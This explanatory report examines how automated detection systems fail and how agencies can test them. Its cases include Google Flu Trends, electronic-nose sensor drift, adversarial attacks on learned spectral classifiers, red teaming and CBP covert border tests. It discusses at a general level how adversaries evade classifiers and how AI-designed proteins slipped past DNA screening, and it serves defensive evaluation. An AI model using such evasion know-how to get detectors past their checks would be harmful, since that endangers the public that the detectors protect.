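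Google attributed the 2012–13 error to unusually heavy flu searching in early 2013, according to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*. That could explain errors in part of one season, but not estimates that had been too high since 2011. Lazer and colleagues suspected changes to Google's own search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could lead healthy people to search for flu. Searches about flu treatments, and about telling flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the researchers could not fully test their explanation because Google had never published its 45 search terms.

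"The Parable of Google Flu" criticised Google for ignoring recent official figures. A simple projection from older CDC data had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data contained useful information, but Google lost much of its value by using it alone.

Google retrained the model for 2013–14 and said that it had performed within its historical range. Lazer's team published its own evaluation of that season as *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. For 2014–15, Google added CDC data during the season, but in August 2015 it stopped publishing estimates and offered the search data to outside researchers, including the CDC's flu division. Google told MobiHealthNews that the change did not reflect a loss of confidence in the data (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

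ARGO, a successor to Google Flu Trends, repeatedly readjusts its search terms to fit the latest two years of official data. It outperformed Flu Trends on data from March 2009 to July 2015, according to The Living Library. That comparison favours ARGO somewhat, because its designers already knew how Flu Trends had failed. Google researchers later used language models to track flu, and Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* describes close matches with past flu rates, which the original Flu Trends also achieved.

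Flu models are unusually easy to check because the CDC publishes new flu figures every week. Officials watching for a deliberate release of a rare disease have no similar regular data that would reveal a faulty model.

### The National Biosurveillance Integration Center

The National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which Congress created in 2007, depends on other agencies to share their data. In 2015 GAO found that few partners participated fully in the center's activities, and GAO had long reported that the center lacked a clear purpose. GAO's options for Congress ranged from strengthening the center to repealing the law that created it.

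By 2023 the center was taking steps to get better data, more staff and new technology. But its plans had no clear performance measures, according to Sherman. One milestone was to strengthen relationships with other parts of DHS, but the plans did not explain how the center would do this or measure its progress. Without such measures, a new source of alerts could produce more reports without anyone knowing whether it helped detect outbreaks sooner.

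DHS and the center had looked for new data sources in a $300,000 competition. DHS's *Hidden Signals Challenge* lists restricted access to health records and a lack of confidence in data sources among the problems the competition was meant to address. The 2018 winner combined Twitter posts and Google searches with other disease reports. The runner-up used machine learning to look for unusual clusters in emergency patients' complaints, and its team was testing a prototype with New York City. Judges scored designs on criteria such as originality, impact and feasibility, so the prizes are not evidence that any of them could detect an outbreak with a tolerable number of false alarms.

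### Language models, news and wastewater

Newer systems use language models, which can read reports that older software could only search for keywords. *Public health round-up* announced in 2025 a version of EIOS, the World Health Organization's news-monitoring system, with added artificial intelligence. More than 110 countries use the system. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its use at Germany's public health institute in 2023, before the upgrade, and noted that such evaluations are rare.

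Much of the research on medical records is about finding infected patients, which is only the first step in detecting an outbreak. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* (Martinez, Rozova and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that searched more than 187,000 patient messages and found 3,048 reporting COVID-19 infections. Nearly 98% of these did not appear elsewhere in the records as positive cases. Such software could make case counts much more complete, but introducing it would also raise them suddenly, as a coding change does. For known human diseases other than COVID-19, the reviewers found only three research articles and a survey.

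In *EpiGuard*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to gather official data, choose among more than 30 forecasting methods and issue a risk level. They tested four-week forecasts on the latest weeks of five Chinese and ten American data series, after training on the earlier weeks. The average improvement over the next-best system was about 10% on the Chinese series and 14% on the American ones.

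A better forecast does not necessarily produce better alerts, however, and Wei and colleagues report no false alarm rate. Their rules suggest it could be high. With enough data, the system declares a "critical" risk whenever the latest count is in the top tenth of past counts. For a disease with no long-term trend, that would happen about one week in ten. If the system followed 50 such diseases in one region, it would issue about five critical warnings a week, plus any triggered by forecasts. Where data is scarce, the language model sets the risk level itself, and the forecasting tests did not cover those judgments.

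The evidence on speed comes from one outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection. The system predicted a rise before the official notice, while the comparison systems barely reacted. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose an outbreak they already knew about. They would also need to count how often the system predicted a similar rise and no outbreak followed.

*Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, a 2025 study from Brazil, calculated lead time only for warnings that came during an outbreak or within four weeks of one. This is a reasonable way to measure delay, but it leaves out missed outbreaks. A system that missed nine outbreaks and caught the tenth a month early would have an average lead time of a month. The study therefore also measured the share of outbreaks caught and the share of warnings that matched an outbreak.

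Wastewater monitoring does not depend on people seeing a doctor or searching the web. Laboratories measure genetic material that infected people shed into sewers, then compare the amount with earlier samples. But if heavy rain doubles the flow through a sewer, the concentration of a virus halves even though just as many people are infected. Analysts can correct for this by multiplying concentration by flow, but that does not correct for the similar jump or drop that a change of laboratory method can cause. Even when an alert is correct, health officials still have to find out who is ill.

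The best-known success story about automated outbreak detection has the same weakness as the cyclosporiasis example. *AI-driven epidemic intelligence*, a 2025 review, repeats the claim that the company BlueDot detected COVID-19 before public health agencies raised the alarm. BlueDot also uses human moderators, according to *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*, so the software may not have made the detection alone. To judge the system, an evaluator would need a dated list of every warning it sent in the same year as the COVID-19 alert, including warnings that no outbreak followed. An agency can ask a vendor to start keeping such a list, with the software version recorded for each alert, and regularly compare it with confirmed outbreaks.

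## Keeping chemical sensors accurate as conditions change

Unlike flu forecasters, who can check their software against new official figures every week, owners of chemical detectors have no similar data to check theirs against. A detector may go years without being exposed to a dangerous substance, while its sensors age, the seasons change and it is moved to another site. Its software keeps reporting identifications despite these changes. Most evidence on how quickly accuracy declines comes from laboratory research on classifiers and common industrial gases, not from the portable instruments that responders carry.

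### How a gas becomes a pattern

Much of the research uses metal-oxide sensors. In the usual kind, oxygen from the air settles on a hot film and traps some of the film's electrons, which raises its electrical resistance. Many gases react with this oxygen, which frees the electrons and lowers the resistance. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026), an "electronic nose" usually combines 4 to 16 such sensors, made of different materials or run at different temperatures.

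Each sensor responds to many gases, so the software has to compare readings from several sensors. Suppose an idealised pair of sensors reads 80 and 40 for ethanol, and 50 and 50 for acetone. At half the concentration, all the readings halve, but the ratio between the two sensors stays at 2 for ethanol and 1 for acetone. A classifier that sets the boundary at a ratio of 1.5 can distinguish the two gases at any concentration.

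If damp air adds 20 to both readings, the ethanol sample reads 100 and 60, a ratio of 1.67, and the classifier still labels it correctly. But a faint ethanol sample that used to read 20 and 10 now reads 40 and 30, a ratio of 1.33, so the classifier labels it acetone.

Ageing can cause the same mistake with a strong sample. If the first sensor loses 30% of its sensitivity, the two sensors read 56 and 40 for the original ethanol sample, a ratio of 1.4. A gradual change in how a sensor responds to the same substance is called sensor drift. Heat slowly alters the film, some vapours bond to it permanently, and the sensors in an array rarely age at the same rate.

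Ion mobility instruments have related problems. They time charged molecules as an electric field pulls them through a tube of gas. Collisions with the gas usually make bulkier molecules arrive later, but two substances with similar arrival times can look alike. Molecules also compete for a limited supply of charge, so the signal from one substance depends on what else is in the air. Water can cling to the charged molecules and change their arrival times, and residue can build up inside the instrument as it ages. The accuracy figures below come mainly from metal-oxide sensors and are little guide to how fast an ion mobility instrument would deteriorate.

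### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build a detector and the data the detector receives in use. In the table, x is a reading, y is the correct label, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given a reading.

| Shift | What changes | Chemical example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | p(x) changes, while p(y\|x) stays the same | Engineers trained the classifier on strong samples, but most vapours at the site are faint |
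| Changed frequencies | p(y) changes, while each substance still produces the same readings | A factory switches solvents, and acetone falls from half of all samples to one in a hundred |
| Changed relation | p(y\|x) changes because the sensor now responds differently | The first sensor ages, and a reading of 56 and 40 that used to mean acetone now means ethanol |

A real detector may face all of these changes at once. Software can find changed inputs by comparing new readings with the training data, even if nobody knows what was in the air. Changed frequencies make a classifier's scores too high or too low, just as a low base rate does. A changed relation is harder to notice, because the readings can stay within their familiar range while their meaning changes. Software that checked only for unusual inputs would not flag a reading of 56 and 40. To find the error, someone has to test the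 detector on a sample with known contents.

### One sensor array over 36 months

The best-known evidence on drift comes from a dataset that Vergara and colleagues introduced in 2012 with *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*. They used the same 16 metal-oxide sensors throughout and controlled the conditions tightly. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, in ten batches that cover 36 months. (The start and end dates on the same page, January 2007 and February 2011, are about four years apart.)

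Within any one batch, the gases are easy to tell apart. Accuracy is between 98.9% and 100% in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Accuracy falls when time passes between training and testing. According to the 2026 review, Vergara and colleagues found that it fell from 95% to less than 60% after 36 months without correction.

Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, showed how easily a test can miss the effect of sensor drift. They cross-validated classification methods on all ten batches mixed together, then trained the same methods on the 3,633 measurements in the first five batches and tested them on the 10,277 in the last five. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct)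 with recall (the share of samples it correctly identifies).

| Method | All batches mixed | Early batches for training, late ones for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine (draws boundaries between groups) | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Vergara and colleagues' drift correction | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Schaller and colleagues' method | 0.99 | 0.76 |

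A buyer who saw only the mixed test would have had no reason to prefer one method to another. The low score for Vergara and colleagues' correction is a little unfair, because they designed it to learn from new batches as they arrived and this test provided none. But a detector in the field may not get new labelled batches either.

### Naming the gas before its release

Vergara and colleagues published another popular dataset in 2013. They placed 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel and made 18,000 measurements of ten gases over 16 months. Each measurement lasted 260 seconds, and the gas entered the tunnel after 20 seconds.

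In *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* (2022), Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first tenth of a second of each measurement, almost 20 seconds before the gas was released. It identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten gases.

The file names record when each measurement took place, and they show that the experimenters ran the gases in separate batches, sometimes weeks apart, and never alternated them between trials. The sensors' resting resistance changed over time, so it indicated which batch a measurement came from, and therefore which gas was present. The original paper mentions a random order, which readers could easily assume applied to the gases too.

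This is data leakage, where the test data contains a clue to the answer that would not exist in use. A random split makes it worse, because it puts measurements from the same afternoon in both the training and the test set. On a real street, a sensor's resting resistance does not help predict which gas will arrive next, so any accuracy gained from that clue would disappear.

The standard remedy for drift is to subtract each sensor's reading at the start of a trial from its later readings. When Dennler and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell to chance at the start of the trial, but five seconds later, still 15 seconds before the release, it was clearly above chance again. The sensors were also drifting slightly within each trial, and this drift differed between batches.

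The team then selected the least affected data: three gases that the experimenters had recorded close together, without the sensor that drifted most. Until the gas release, accuracy after subtraction stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, then it rose to just above 60%. These sensors were slightly to one side of the gas stream, which may explain some of the loss. Still, 60% on three gases is far below the near-perfect scores that researchers had reported on ten.

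Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the data without precautions, and at least one of them reported 100% accuracy. Their criticism is especially credible because Fonollosa, who helped create the dataset, co-authored the paper. They praise the original team for publishing the timestamps that made the discovery possible.

The dataset remains in use. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses it to study how recognition worsens as sensors get farther from the gas, and the 2026 review calls it "an ideal testbed" for methods that must cope with sensor ageing. Splitting the data by distance would not remove the clue, because readings taken at different distances can still come from the same batch.

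Training and test data should come from different recording sessions, with the test sessions later, as they would be in use. Every gas should be recorded in several sessions, ideally in random order. If each gas appears in only one session, no split can give a sound test. An overseer can also ask a vendor to repeat Dennler and colleagues' check on readings from before the gas is released. If the classifier does better than chance on those readings, its other scores are suspect.

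### Humidity, noise and small training sets

The studies so far used classifiers, but Morris and Simon (2024) simulated an anomaly detector in *Computationally predicting the performance of gas sensor arrays for anomaly detection*, with funding from CWMD. They modelled a fruit-ripening room, where the amounts of carbon dioxide, ethylene and water vapour vary. Two simulated sensors weighed the gas that soaked into a porous material. The software drew a tight boundary around most of the normal readings and raised an alarm for any reading outside it.

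In one run, after training on 100 normal readings, the detector caught 76% of the anomalies, and 84% of its alarms were real. The test had 50 anomalies and 100 normal readings, so the detector caught 38 anomalies and raised seven false alarms. At that 7% false alarm rate, a detector taking a reading every minute would raise about 100 false alarms a day. The tested detector caught every build-up of carbon dioxide but missed every failure of the ethylene supply, so its average detection rate is a poor guide to how well it catches any particular fault.

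Some of the misses were unavoidable. Apart from noise, the simulated readings follow

m = Hp

where p lists the amounts of the three gases, m lists the two sensor readings, and H gives each sensor's response to each gas. Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, so different mixtures can produce exactly the same pair of readings. A change in humidity can therefore hide a change in another gas or be mistaken for one. Better software cannot separate identical readings, but another sensor that responds differently might.

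In repeated simulations, the detector did worse as humidity varied more and as the sensors became noisier. More training data helped, but little beyond about 200 readings. Morris and Simon warn that a detector trained in a room with steady humidity will do worse in one where it varies more, and may need retraining. The 200 figure applies only to their simple room. They left out temperature changes and sensor ageing, so a detector on a street would probably need far more data, from every season.

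### The strongest corrections of 2025 and 2026

Schaller and colleagues' software had a recall of 0.76 in their test, compared with 0.60 for the next best method, a neural network. It still got about a quarter of the samples wrong. The software tries many kinds of classifier with different settings, then combines the ones that work best. Ten repeated runs gave nearly identical results, which shows that the procedure is stable but not that it would work on another array.

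A field trial offers better evidence of how detectors perform outdoors. For *Data processing approaches for sensors humidity and drift compensation*, Ratti and Capelli (2026) monitored smells at the fence of an Italian waste plant. They trained a classifier on samples from four campaigns between March and September 2024, then tested it on samples from March and July 2025. Without correction, the classifier was 44% accurate and recognised only 4% of the organic waste smells. Correction raised its accuracy to between 88% and 93%.

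One way to correct metal-oxide sensors for humidity is to estimate what each sensor should read in clean air at the current humidity, then measure its response relative to that estimate. One version updates the estimate from a sliding window of recent data. Another uses several months of data to find and remove changes in the readings that are unrelated to the smells.

Most of this impressive improvement came from correcting for a drastic change in one sensor's clean-air reading after the training period, which had made the uncorrected classifier perform badly. The trial is therefore better evidence of recovery from a fault than of correction for slow ageing. The researchers had also made the task easier by merging two kinds of smell that the instrument could not easily separate. The classifier got all 11 clean-air samples in the test right, but with so few samples, its false alarm rate could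 still be as high as 24%, even if the samples were independent.

*Sensor-Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation* (2026) returns to the 2012 dataset and uses unlabelled readings from later batches. A "teacher" classifier trained on the old, labelled data estimates how likely each gas is for every new reading. A "student" then learns from the teacher's estimates for both old and new readings. Over 30 random test splits, this improved accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 59%) compared with an earlier correction method. The researchers tuned one important setting on labelled samples from the later batch, so a user in the field would need such samples too.

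According to the 2026 review, so many teams use the 2012 dataset that they may be fitting their methods to its peculiarities. One alternative is *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, a dataset that Wörner and colleagues published in 2025. It has 700 recordings of three substances, made over 12 months with a 62-sensor commercial instrument. A correction that worked on both datasets without changes would be much more convincing than another small gain on the older one.

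### Recalibration or continuous adaptation

To recalibrate a detector, a technician exposes it to a known sample and corrects its response. The sample provides ground truth, but recalibration takes staff time and interrupts monitoring, and errors can go unnoticed between visits. In continuous adaptation, the software avoids these interruptions by adjusting itself to new readings, usually without labels.

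*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) describes software that adjusts itself after every reading. It picks the most likely gas, treats that answer as correct and learns from it. In a simulation with five odours and 50 stages of drift, the software trained on labelled data for the first ten stages and then adapted without labels. It stayed more accurate than versions with parts of the system removed or the adaptation switched off.

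It also beat several older methods on the 2012 dataset, but that comparison uses only the gas on which each method did best. The owner of a safety detector would need the result for the gas on which the method did worst. The design also draws on a 2020 network by Imam and Cleland, whose paper is one of the 18 that Dennler and colleagues list.

Like adaptive radiation software, chemical sensor software that learns from its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation*, wrong labels can build up and reduce performance. The software can also treat a slow but real change as part of the baseline.

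Suppose a leaking pipe raises a sensor's reading by one unit a day, and an alarm sounds when the reading is more than 10 units above the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the alarm sounds on day 11. If the software instead uses the average of the previous ten days as its baseline, the reading is never more than 5.5 units above it, so the alarm stays silent even after the reading has risen by 100 units.

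Correcting for a measured cause is safer. If a separate instrument measures a rise in humidity, the software can correct for humidity without assuming that every other change is harmless. Ratti and Capelli's method does this, but its sliding window also needs recent readings from clean air, and someone has to confirm that the air was clean.

Regular recalibration with limited adaptation in between is probably best for a security detector. The owner can run a frozen copy of the original software alongside the adaptive version and record how much the two differ. Once the difference reaches a set limit, the adaptive version should stop adapting until a technician has tested it with a known sample. The frozen copy may raise more false alarms as the sensors age, so it is mainly useful for measuring how much the adaptive version has changed.

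### Chemical alarms in the 1991 Gulf War

After the Gulf War, officials spent years trying to work out what its chemical alarms had meant. The automatic alarms that US troops used followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. They sounded thousands of times. Troops put on masks and tested the air with hand-held kits, and the Defense Department came to regard nearly all the alarms as false. In its final report in 1996, the Presidential Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses found no persuasive evidence that Iraq had deliberately used chemical weapons during the war.

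A real release did occur, however, in March 1991, when US troops blew up an Iraqi ammunition depot at Khamisiyah without knowing that some of the rockets there contained nerve agent. The Defense Department acknowledged this in 1996. It later estimated from computer models that about 100,000 troops might have been exposed to levels it considered too low to set off the alarms.

Commanders therefore learned little from either an alarm or its absence. Most of the alarms that sounded were probably false, and the troops downwind of Khamisiyah may have heard none. Investigators could rarely settle individual cases afterwards, because the vapour had gone and laboratories had samples to test from only a few alarms. Machine learning would not have supplied the missing evidence, but a log of each alarm's raw readings, the weather and the detector's latest test with a known sample would have shown investigators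 which detectors were working properly.

### A monitoring routine

An agency can build a routine from the remedies above:

1. Test the detector regularly with reference samples, which are harmless substances of known identity and strength. Dennler and colleagues consider frequent reference measurements essential for research data, and the reasoning is the same for a detector in use. One substance is not enough, because the sensors in an array age at different rates. Faint samples matter too, since a small change that leaves a strong sample unaffected can cause the software to misidentify a faint one.

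2. Check the inputs continuously. The software should compare humidity, temperature and each sensor's clean-air reading with the ranges in its training data, and report an unfamiliar reading as unfamiliar instead of forcing it into the nearest category. A check of this kind could have caught the sensor at the waste plant soon after it changed. It cannot catch a changed relation if the readings still look normal, which is why the reference samples remain necessary.

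3. Keep dated test sets. Each labelled sample needs a record of the date, the instrument, the weather and the software version. The agency should test every update on samples collected after the training data, and keep the newest set away from the developers. It should also rerun the older sets, because an update that suits this summer's air may have become worse in winter conditions.

4. Decide in advance when to withdraw the detector. The rule should name the person who must act on it. Google could have seen that Flu Trends was wrong long before the error made headlines, but too few people were looking.

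A rule for withdrawing detectors involves the same kind of trade-off as an alarm threshold. Suppose staff test a detector with a reference sample every morning, repeat the test if it fails, and withdraw the detector if it fails twice. If the tests are independent, a detector that identifies the sample 95% of the time would fail both tests on one morning in 400. A detector whose accuracy had fallen to 60% would fail both on 16% of mornings, so staff would have about a 70% chance of withdrawing it within a week and a 91% chance within two weeks.

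Two weeks may be too long at a busy site. Staff could run more tests each day or withdraw the detector after a single failure, but either change would lead them to withdraw more working detectors and need more spares. The agency has to buy those spares before it adopts the rule, because a supervisor with no replacement will be tempted to leave a failing detector in service.

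## Allowing for an adversary who adapts

Humidity and ageing can affect a sensor, but a smuggler can also try to make it fail by choosing what to bring and when. A detector's average error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform against a smuggler, because the average assumes that threats appear in the same mix as in the test. Researchers have fooled learned spectral classifiers by altering digital data, but it is not known whether anyone could do the same to a detector in the field.

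### Average and worst-case performance

Two hypothetical programs should each reject every token in a set numbered from 1 to 1,000. Program A always rejects 999 of the tokens and always accepts the other one. Program B has a 2% chance of accepting any token, whatever its number. If someone draws tokens at random, A is wrong 0.1% of the time and B 2%, so A looks 20 times better. But if someone who knows how both programs work picks a token to fool them, A is wrong every time and B is still wrong only 2% of the time.

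Let qᵢ be the share of trials that use token i, and mᵢ the program's error rate on that token. Then

average error = Σ qᵢmᵢ

worst-case error = max mᵢ

The tester sets each token's share of a trial, but once the detector is in use, the adversary can choose the token with the highest error rate every time.

Most real smugglers would fall somewhere between the hat and the expert, because they know a little about the detector but can't try as often as they like. Someone who could keep trying without penalty would have a better than even chance of getting past program B within 35 attempts, but at a border the first failure may end in arrest.

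Random testing will probably miss a weakness like program A's if the weakness is rare enough. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. Testers would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance, while an adversary who knew where the failure was would need one attempt.

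Testers usually can't calculate the worst case, so they attack the software as well as they can and record how it does. A weak attack can therefore make the software look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a score against a fixed adversary matters only if that adversary would be expected to find the failures. The researchers chose defences they suspected of merely confusing the usual tests, then devised new attacks that cut the measured accuracy dramatically.

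Researchers disagree about how pessimistic an agency should be. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) treats the problem as a game in which the defender trains a classifier and the adversary then observes it and responds. If several responses suit the adversary equally well, the defender assumes the most damaging one. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) models opponents who pursue goals of their own rather than trying to cause any error at all. That seems a better description of a smuggler, who gains from a missed detection but not from making the software confuse tile with fertiliser. However, this approach depends on the agency correctly judging what its opponents want.

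### Tests on learned spectral classifiers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the US standards institute NIST, states that people have demonstrated deliberate attacks on machine learning systems under real-world conditions and that widely used defences have limits. Its introductory examples of fooled classifiers involve cameras, however, not radiation or chemical sensors.

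*Application of adversarial learning for identification of radionuclides in gamma-ray spectra* provides the closest evidence for radiation. The study found that small deliberate changes to recorded spectra could fool a neural network that identifies radioactive materials. It proposed a defence, trained the network on simulated spectra and tested it on real measurements. The changes were made to the recorded data, not to the radiation that reached a detector.

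Hyperspectral images, taken from aircraft or satellites, record many narrow bands of light at each point, which software uses to label the ground as meadow, bare soil and so on. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, tested six classifiers designed to resist manipulation. On one benchmark dataset, the six scored 94% to 99% on ordinary data and 14% to 79% on manipulated data. The researchers then retrained all six with manipulated examples, a defence called adversarial training. Every classifier improved, by 3 to 18 percentage points, but the weakest still labelled only 23% of the manipulated data correctly.

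The same researchers applied two versions of this defence to a standard neural network. The table gives the network's accuracy on another dataset, first on ordinary data and then under three kinds of digital manipulation.

| Defence | Ordinary data | Weakest manipulation | Stronger manipulation | Strongest manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 92.5% | 83.9% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
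| A version developed for other remote-sensing images | 95.8% | 14.6% | 6.2% | 3.6% |

A buyer who saw only the ordinary scores would choose the second version, which is nearly useless under manipulation. If the buyer also saw the results of the weakest test, they might think the first version had almost solved the problem.

Defending a classifier can also make it less accurate in ordinary use. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev lists accuracy and resistance to adversaries among the qualities that an organisation cannot maximise together. The loss looks small for the six classifiers. Their ordinary accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on the first dataset, and for two of them it rose. But even a small loss would be hard to manage at a border. If accuracy fell by one percentage point and the extra errors were all false alarms, ten million trucks would set off another 100,000 of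 them.

Accuracy under manipulation also doesn't measure how often a detector misses threats. Zhang and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the remaining errors tended to fall into one category. For example, the model often labeled bare soil as meadow. In a security detector, it would matter a great deal whether that category was harmless. An overseer should ask what share of each kind of threat the software labels harmless under manipulation.

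Conditions in these experiments were quite different from those at a working port. The researchers could alter the data directly, and in the strongest tests they had full knowledge of the classifier. A smuggler has to change what a physical sensor records, despite noise and with no chance to check the result, which may be much harder. But researchers usually allow themselves only small changes, and a real adversary is not bound by that limit. Carlini and colleagues think that software that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too. That is a reasonable presumption for images and computer files, which an adversary can edit, but less so for sensor readings.

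Some learned spectral classifiers are known to be vulnerable to digital attacks. A capable adversary could plausibly exploit a similar weakness in a detector in use, since the software works on the same general principles and physical attacks have succeeded against cameras. Nobody appears to have published a physical or field test of such an attack on a learned radiation or chemical detector, although agencies may have run some in secret. It is also unknown how products such as ERNIE would perform, how much effort an attack would take, or whether learned software is any easier to evade than the fixed rules it replaces. Fixed rules also have weaknesses, which stay the same for years.

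### Independent red teams

A red team is a group that an agency asks to defeat its own defences. To be useful, the team has to adapt its attacks to the detector it is testing. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with standard, unadapted attacks to be of very limited value, because those attacks were designed for other systems. They also warn that researchers who have worked hard on a defence can easily believe that it works. A vendor's own team has the same problem, and it also has a financial interest in selling the detector.

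Before the exercise, the agency should write down what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Otherwise the vendor can dismiss any failure afterwards as unrealistic. The red team should normally have full knowledge of the software. If the team cannot defeat the software even then, a less informed adversary will probably fail too. A test in which the team knew nothing gives no assurance about an adversary who knows more. The developers must not see the team's cases beforehand, as the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal's tests showed.

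The team needs to run another exercise after every software update. Rerunning the old cases shows whether earlier repairs still work, but the team also needs new cases because the developers will have fixed the software against the old ones. Software that adapts continuously can change without a formal update, so the agency has to schedule retests.

Varied sensors make the adversary's job harder if they fail in different ways. Suppose two of the imaginary token programs each wrongly accept 10 of the 1,000 numbers. If their errors are unrelated, there is only about a 10% chance that even one number gets past both. If they wrongly accept the same 10 numbers, all 10 do. Two products sold under different names may be closer to the second case if they were trained on the same data.

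Agencies can also limit who has the software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to the level of risk for tools that can help design both vaccines and harmful viruses. Its reasoning also applies to detectors, since restricting access makes misuse less likely and gives the owner a basis for overseeing use. Port officers need the alarm and the reason for it, while a red team needs the complete model. The agency should know who holds every copy, including those at contractors and laboratories.

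### Covert tests at the border

A red team in a laboratory tests the software, but a covert test, in which agency staff try to smuggle a test source through a working port, also tests the officers. CBP counts the test as a success only if an officer detects and intercepts the source. *Border Security* (Kutz, 2006) describes a GAO test in which the portals alarmed, but officers cleared the vehicles on evidence they had no established way to verify.

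GAO reported in 2014 that CBP's covert-testing team ran 144 operations at 86 locations between fiscal years 2006 and 2013. These tests predate the machine learning now used on some portals. The team's budget for the last five of those years was $1 million, which also covered other kinds of covert tests. CBP had spent more than $2.5 billion on radiation detection since 1995.

GAO made two somewhat conflicting criticisms of how CBP chose its tests. The first was that the team had not picked its sites at random, so the results couldn't be generalised to all 655 sites on its list. GAO calculated that 85 randomly chosen tests a year would be enough to estimate the national success rate to within 10 percentage points, but the team had averaged 18 tests a year. The second criticism was that CBP had no risk assessment to help it decide which materials, places and equipment to test first.

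A random sample would measure the average success rate, which helps Congress judge whether the whole programme is improving. But a smuggler doesn't pick a port at random, and the national rate could be 90% even if one port failed every time. CBP can afford only 18 tests a year, so it would do better to look for the worst failures, as GAO's recommendation on risk implies, even though it would then have no national figure.

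Follow-up was also weak. The team meant to report every year but had issued only three reports since 2007. The two most recent described several of the same problems, including officers who did not follow procedure and equipment that did not always work as designed. CBP tracked the fixes recommended in these reports but not those that individual tests had shown were needed. The Border Patrol acted in 2013 on deficiencies that covert tests had first found in 2009, so an adversary who discovered them would have had up to four years to use them. DHS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations.

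### Repair first, publish later

A recent case from biology shows a faster way to handle a weakness. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study in *Science*, found that software for screening DNA orders could miss some AI-designed versions of proteins of concern. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers followed a practice from computer security, in which people who find a flaw keep it confidential until a repair is ready. They worked privately for ten months with partners, including DNA companies and biosecurity organisations, on testing methods and repairs, and published only after the repairs were in wide use.

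The researchers then had to decide how much to publish. Some of the officials and experts they consulted wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, and some wanted restraint. The researchers divided the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and software. Scientists who want the restricted material apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, giving their name, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement before receiving the data. The rules allow for releasing material once the risk has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement.

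Adversaries can still adapt after a detector is fixed. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one scientist was glad that researchers had recognised the problem early, but thought that predicting which harmful proteins people might create in future was a significant challenge.

Detectors would be harder to repair than screening software, which a company can update quickly. A weakness in a portal may lie in the sensor itself, and replacing a fleet takes years. An agency that withholds details of a weakness until it is repaired may therefore never release them. It should set a date by which someone outside the programme reviews any weakness still unrepaired, even if the public is not told.

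### The dispute over secrecy

Congress received the full version of GAO's 2014 report in July. The public version, released in October, gives the number of covert tests CBP ran but omits the results because DHS judged them too sensitive.

The case for withholding such results is strong, since they would show smugglers what gets through. Secrecy also adds uncertainty, which may deter people who can't risk a failed attempt.

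The case against relying on secrecy starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, the old rule in cryptography of assuming that the adversary knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, provided that it is easy to replace if it leaks and that nobody can work it out by using the system. Today's random choice of trucks for inspection meets both conditions. A permanent weakness in a sensor fails the first, so an agency that relies on keeping it secret has no remedy if an adversary discovers it.

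Secrecy also hides poor work. Outside scientists found the flaws in many published defences because they could examine them, but they can't do that for a detector whose software, test data and results are all secret. A vendor may also withhold these from the buyer for commercial reasons, and then the buyer doesn't know what the detector misses.

Cryptography is an imperfect model, because its designers can publish a method and rely on a secret key to keep it secure. Detectors have no equivalent of that key, so publishing their failures is not safe. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but independent testers with security clearance should still have the software, the raw results and the freedom to choose their own cases.

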